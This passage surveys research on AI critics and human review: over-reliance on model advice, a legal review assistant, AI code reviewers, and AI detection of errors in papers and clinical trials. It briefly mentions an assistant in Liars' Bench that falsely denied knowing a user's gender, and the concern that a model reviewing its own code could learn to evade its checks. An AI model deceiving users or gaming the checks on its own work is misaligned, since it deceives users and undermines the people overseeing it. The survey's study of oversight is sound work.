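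The study can't establish that the help caused the decline, because the researchers recruited people for each condition separately and have no record of assigning them at random. But a less able group should have done worse whether the model was right or wrong, and the groups with help did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong. The simplest explanation is that many people followed the model.

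The details support this explanation. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions in Liars' Bench and 16% of the time on a set about which of two chatbot replies a user preferred. People still followed the ranking when it was hidden, perhaps because the top candidate came with the most convincing reason.

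In one example from Liars' Bench, a user asked an assistant which statement about eating disorders matched the user's demographic group. The assistant chose "statistically less likely", which assumed that the user was male, then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. Three people working alone all called this deceptive. Another three saw a list of answers that included both the correct reading and Sonnet's favored answer, which was that the assistant had told the truth. Two of them chose Sonnet's answer.

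Subtasks were meant to keep people involved, but they often left people little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already answered 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing a chain of answers that led to Gemini's conclusion.

Some of the harm probably came from bad advice, not only from people trusting good-looking advice too much. On two sets of factual questions, the models that gave the advice couldn't search the web, while the versions used to measure the models' own accuracy could. On one of these sets, people's accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's candidates. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently. But both lowered it on detailed robot plans that were unsafe, from 89.7% when people worked alone to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks.

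Over-reliance also removes one of the main reasons for using a human judge, which is that people and models make different mistakes. Choosing the right answer whenever either Sonnet or the unaided people had it would give 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. With people who had seen Sonnet's candidates, the maximum would be about 72%. In practice, nobody has a reliable way to choose. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and judges, and even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. A critic could cause the same loss if it shares the author's blind spots and the judge adopts its view.

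### Recommendations that reviewers could check

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit from assistance. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond to the lawsuit. Before granting one in a debt collection case, a California court has to check, among other things, that the documents support the amount owed and that the plaintiff sued in time. The files average about 55 pages, and attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes per case.

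The researchers built an assistant that reviews a case one requirement at a time:

1. It searches the case file for relevant pages.
2. A language model picks out quotes and tables that bear on the requirement.
3. A program looks for each of these in the original documents and discards any it can't find.
4. The model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, citing the remaining quotes and tables.

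The reviewer can open the page that contains each quote. For example, an explanation that gives the date of the last payment comes with the sentence from the complaint that states that date.

Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training. With the assistant, average accuracy on each requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher and reviews took about 26% less time. Errors about the balance owed at the time the original lender wrote off the debt fell by 62%, and errors about the date of the last payment and the deadline for suing fell by 47%.

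The precision and recall figures show that nearly all of the assistant's improvement on the written-off balance requirement came from fewer false alarms. Only 14 of 204 reviews involved a case with a defect in that balance. Students without the assistant caught 11 of the defects and raised about 26 false alarms, while those with it caught 12 and raised about 9. The assistant did help students catch more defects in cases where the plaintiff had requested more than the original complaint allowed (17 of 18, compared with 11 without it). The sample contains too few defects to show whether the assistant helps reviewers catch them in general.

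Some students followed the assistant's wrong recommendations on points that unassisted students had judged correctly. But the assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they were slightly more accurate than the assistant on six of the seven requirements, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### What made the difference

Accounting for the helping model's accuracy makes the results look less contradictory. The table below shows changes in percentage points.

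| Study | What people saw | Model's own accuracy | Change where model was right | Change where model was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Two answers with explanations | 38% | +17.4 | +5.3, not significant | +9.9 |
| Shi and colleagues, Sonnet | Up to three answers with reasons | 65% | +7.3 | −16.1 | −0.8 |
| Shi and colleagues, Gemini | Subtasks, mostly answered | 63% | +11.5 | −14.4 | +2.0 |
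| Worledge and colleagues | Recommendations with cited quotes | About 93% | – | – | +5.3 |

Sonnet's candidates raised accuracy by 7.3 points where Sonnet was right and lowered it by 16.1 where it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, help from a model that was right about 69% of the time would leave overall accuracy unchanged, and help from one that was right 93% of the time would raise it by about 5.6 points, close to what the law students gained. This is only an illustration, since the people and the questions were different. But it shows that the legal assistant could have produced its overall gain even if the students had relied on it as heavily as the crowd workers relied on Sonnet.

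The overall gain is therefore weak evidence that citations reduce over-reliance. The students' success at catching the assistant's mistakes is better evidence, but the study had no group that saw recommendations without quotes. Shi and colleagues point to an earlier fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues that compared kinds of help more directly. People relied on the model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. A critique could work the same way if it pointed the judge to evidence without giving a verdict.

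The legal task also suits this kind of help because finding a payment date in 55 pages is slow, but checking a quoted sentence takes seconds. A judge can't settle whether a message is deceptive from a single quotation, because they have to weigh what the assistant said against what it seemed to believe. The law students also had training and a checklist, while the crowd workers were answering many kinds of unfamiliar questions.

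People may not check at all unless something prompts them to. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code either was correct, had a defect that made the tests fail, or had a defect that the tests didn't reveal. People readily noticed the defects that made the tests fail. They often missed the others while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that couldn't expose the problem or misread evidence that did.

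The judge that accepted the tree program made the same mistake. It worked through the sample inputs, but only an unusual input would have revealed the error. The critic helped by supplying that input. A critique with a specific failing case might also help people review an agent's code, but Dissanayake and colleagues did not test critiques.

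## Critics in use: code review and published research

When a critic reviews a company's new code or a published paper, there is usually no answer key, only a record of what the critic reported and how people responded. Checking every report gives the critic's precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, but not its recall, the share of real flaws that it reported, because the record doesn't include flaws that neither the critic nor anyone else noticed.

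### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that OpenAI trained as part of two programming models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The critic reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every one inside the company.

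CriticGPT influenced the new reviewer's design, but OpenAI considered CriticGPT unsuitable for practical use. Most earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code, while the new one can read the whole project and run code. With these abilities alone, GPT-5 caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for code review improved it further. The post doesn't describe the training examples or the reward, so outsiders can't tell whether the critic learned from natural bugs, inserted ones or both.

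OpenAI chose to give up some recall for higher precision because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. CriticGPT's search setting controlled a similar trade-off. Trębacz and colleagues want the critic to report the findings that maximize

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm,

where each C is a cost: the cost a real finding saves, the cost of checking it, and the damage a false alarm does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. If a bug would waste an hour later, the critic should report it even when it is only 22% sure. If the bug would waste 10 minutes, the critic needs to be more than 75% sure. A typo that would waste 3 minutes isn't worth reporting even if the critic is certain.

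When a critic's output is used to train another model, missed errors become more important than false alarms, and the critic can use extra information about the task that a deployed reviewer wouldn't have. OpenAI therefore treats training and deployed review as separate jobs.

Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the critic's comments. This rate doesn't measure the critic's precision, because an author might accept a harmless suggestion to get the change approved, or leave a real bug because it is too minor to fix.

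The critic commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. One model both writes and reviews the Codex code, so it might learn to avoid its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that this hasn't seriously weakened the reviews, though they acknowledge that the two kinds of code may differ. But the rates cover only the comments the critic made, so a flaw that the model misses both as author and as reviewer can't lower them.

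OpenAI also measured recall on bugs that an earlier critic had reported and people had confirmed. The new critic found many of the serious ones while using a small fraction of the computation needed to write the code. It found fewer in Codex's code than in human code, and reducing its thinking budget lowered its recall more on Codex's code. Since the test includes only bugs the earlier critic had reported, it doesn't show how many both critics missed.

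Bugs that are found later are better evidence of what reviewers miss. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer approved changes now need follow-up fixes, but they give no figures. They also warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

### What developers do with comments

*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is an independent study of 54,713 review comments that three coding agents (Copilot, Cursor and Codex) made on 341 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Developers or AI agents had marked about 71% of the comments as resolved, which means only that they closed the discussion. Agents did this in about 1,600 cases. A closed discussion is an imperfect sign that the critic was right, as are the records of merged and surviving code used to train the rubric-supervised critic.

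The unresolved comments are also hard to interpret, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 received any reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions and found that comments most often went unresolved because the agent's suggestion was wrong or the developer had made the design choice on purpose. The 93% without a reply may have been wrong, or nobody may have read them.

The best predictor of resolution was whether the comment included replacement code, and developers were less likely to act on long, complex comments, so resolution depends partly on how easy a comment is to act on. Resolution rates also vary a lot between studies. Cynthia and colleagues cite earlier work by Goldman and colleagues in which developers left 60 to 70% of model-written comments unresolved, roughly the reverse of what Cynthia and colleagues found.

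Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports a much more impressive result, with engineers marking fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. Several agents look for bugs in parallel and then check one another's reports, which should remove many false alarms. But the figure leaves out any incorrect findings that engineers ignored. By this measure, the 47% of comments that led to no change would have counted against OpenAI's critic only if someone had marked them incorrect.

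According to ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’*, the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% with human reviewers to 54% with the new system. These figures don't measure how many of the additional comments prevented a bug.

### Mistakes in published mathematics and other research

In a small case report, *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. The AI flagged mistakes in five of the papers, and he confirmed them all himself. Some of the findings were counterexamples to theorems as stated.

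One of the five was his own 2023 paper. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of Theorem 17 described the kernels of certain functions incorrectly. According to its output, the theorem still seemed to hold with the right description. His co-author had independently found the same problem a few months earlier.

All five reports were correct, which is encouraging but leaves a lot of uncertainty. If these papers were a random sample, a 95% interval for the share of correct reports would run from about 48% to 100%. They weren't, and people may be more likely to write about a check that went well.

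The papers with no flags are even less informative. If there were 36 papers, 31 had no flags. If none of those 31 contains a mistake, the AI found every flawed paper, but if ten do, it found only a third of the flawed papers. Castillo-Ramirez says he doesn't know how many mistakes it missed.

He thinks the main advantage of a report is that it is quick to check. If someone claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows him why, he can verify the claim in minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. The theory of critics assumes this difference in effort.

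In economics, it can be much harder to settle whether a reported flaw is real. Pielke, in *The Coming Replication Revolution*, describes an anonymous AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by the inequality researchers Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The audit listed 53 "major defects" and 94 "major contested choices". Zucman called it a hit job, and the auditors published their findings without the underlying code or data. Competent economists may disagree about a contested choice, so counting it as a confirmed flaw would assume that one side is right.

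Larger surveys have to rely on reports that nobody can check in full. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a language model to count mistakes in published AI papers. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. These counts include false alarms and exclude mistakes the model missed. The rise is good evidence of a decline in quality only if the model was equally accurate on old and new papers. It may also partly reflect longer papers, which give authors more chances to make mistakes.

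Some studies measure which reviews editors prefer instead of counting flaws. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* covers a comparison by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard, who had Claude Opus review papers that human reviewers had already assessed. Three former journal editors compared ten pairs of reviews and preferred the AI's 87% of the time. Another model, GPT-5.5, chose the AI's review every time. Editors can prefer a review because it is thorough and clear without knowing whether its criticisms are right. The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, found the study interesting but thought it did not support its headline claims.

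### Errors inserted into clinical trials

Researchers can insert flaws themselves and count how many a critic misses. In October 2026, news outlets reported that models found up to 99% of methodological errors in clinical studies, while human reviewers found about 27%. The figures come from *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*, a preprint by Brian and colleagues. Researchers had inserted the errors deliberately, according to Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*

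The study used two sets of papers:

- The first set came from a 2008 experiment in which 607 people reviewed three papers on clinical trials. The papers contained inserted errors such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random.
- The second set was based on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The errors were of the same 14 types. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the original versions.

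Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in the first set and 99% in the second. None of the 15 models had special training in reviewing medical papers, so these results are prompted baselines. Earlier results were much lower. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* cites a study by Liu and Shah in which GPT-4 found 7 of 13 inserted errors, about as many as human reviewers.

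The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, so some may have stopped once they found a reason to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that a model, by contrast, won't stop looking. The models also benefited from newer guidelines for clinical trials. Still, people miss many errors in such tests. In an experiment described in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, reviewers found an average of three of the nine serious errors inserted, and nearly a quarter found one or none.

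Two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, graded the reviews against a fixed answer key, as Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, an article in the Russian science magazine N + 1. Anthropic also made the winning model, but the key makes favoritism less likely because the graders only have to recognize known errors. However, a detection rate doesn't account for false alarms.

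The researchers therefore also ran the models on unaltered papers, and the models reported flaws in 14 to 29% of these cases. Interia calls these reports false alarms, but also says the most common complaint was that a paper's results didn't support its conclusions well enough. Some of those complaints could be correct, even about papers in leading medical journals. Experts would have to judge each one to establish how many were false, which is the problem that inserting errors was meant to avoid.

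The 99% also doesn't show how well Opus 5.5 would find natural errors. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models on ordinary published trials, using a set of standards for reporting randomized trials. The models recognized properly reported items but didn't reliably detect omissions or methodological flaws. That study used older models and a different task, so part of the contrast may have nothing to do with who made the errors. Running both tests with the same model would help separate the explanations.

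### How common flaws are

Precision depends on how common flaws are. Suppose a critic catches 80% of flawed items and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. The table shows its results on two collections of 1,000 items.

| | Half the items flawed | 5% of the items flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed items | 500 | 50 |
| Correct reports | 400 | 40 |
| False alarms | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 89% | 30% |
| Flawed items among those the critic passes | 100 of 550 (18%) | 10 of 865 (1.2%) |

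To keep 89% precision in the second collection, the critic could raise only 5 false alarms on 950 sound items, a rate of about 0.5%.

Many test sets contain about equal numbers of flawed and sound items. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, for example, Furtmann and Gerard tested models on twenty excerpts from clinical research methods, ten of which contained a major flaw. A balanced set is efficient for comparing critics because it gives each one many chances to miss a flaw or raise a false alarm. But precision and F1 scores from a balanced set don't apply to a journal or software company where flaws are much rarer. Researchers should report the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, so that users can calculate precision for their own proportion of flawed items.

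Small tests also can't establish a low false alarm rate. In a test of ten sound excerpts, a critic that wrongly flags 20% of sound excerpts would flag none about 11% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%, researchers would need to test about 600 sound excerpts without a false alarm.

This adjustment changes the clinical results. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted trial papers contain an error of the kind tested, and a critic catches 99% of them. If it also wrongly flags 14% of the sound papers, it raises 133 false alarms and its precision is about 27%. If it wrongly flags 29%, its precision is about 15%. These figures are pessimistic, since some complaints about the unaltered papers may have been right and serious errors may be more common than 5%.

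A critic with low precision can still be useful if its reports are quick to check. In the second column of the table, someone would have to check 135 reports to find 40 flawed items. If each check takes five minutes, as it might for a counterexample to a lemma, the work takes about 11 hours, far less than reading 1,000 papers. If each report leads to an argument about research methods, dealing with the 95 false alarms could take more effort than finding the 40 real flaws justifies.
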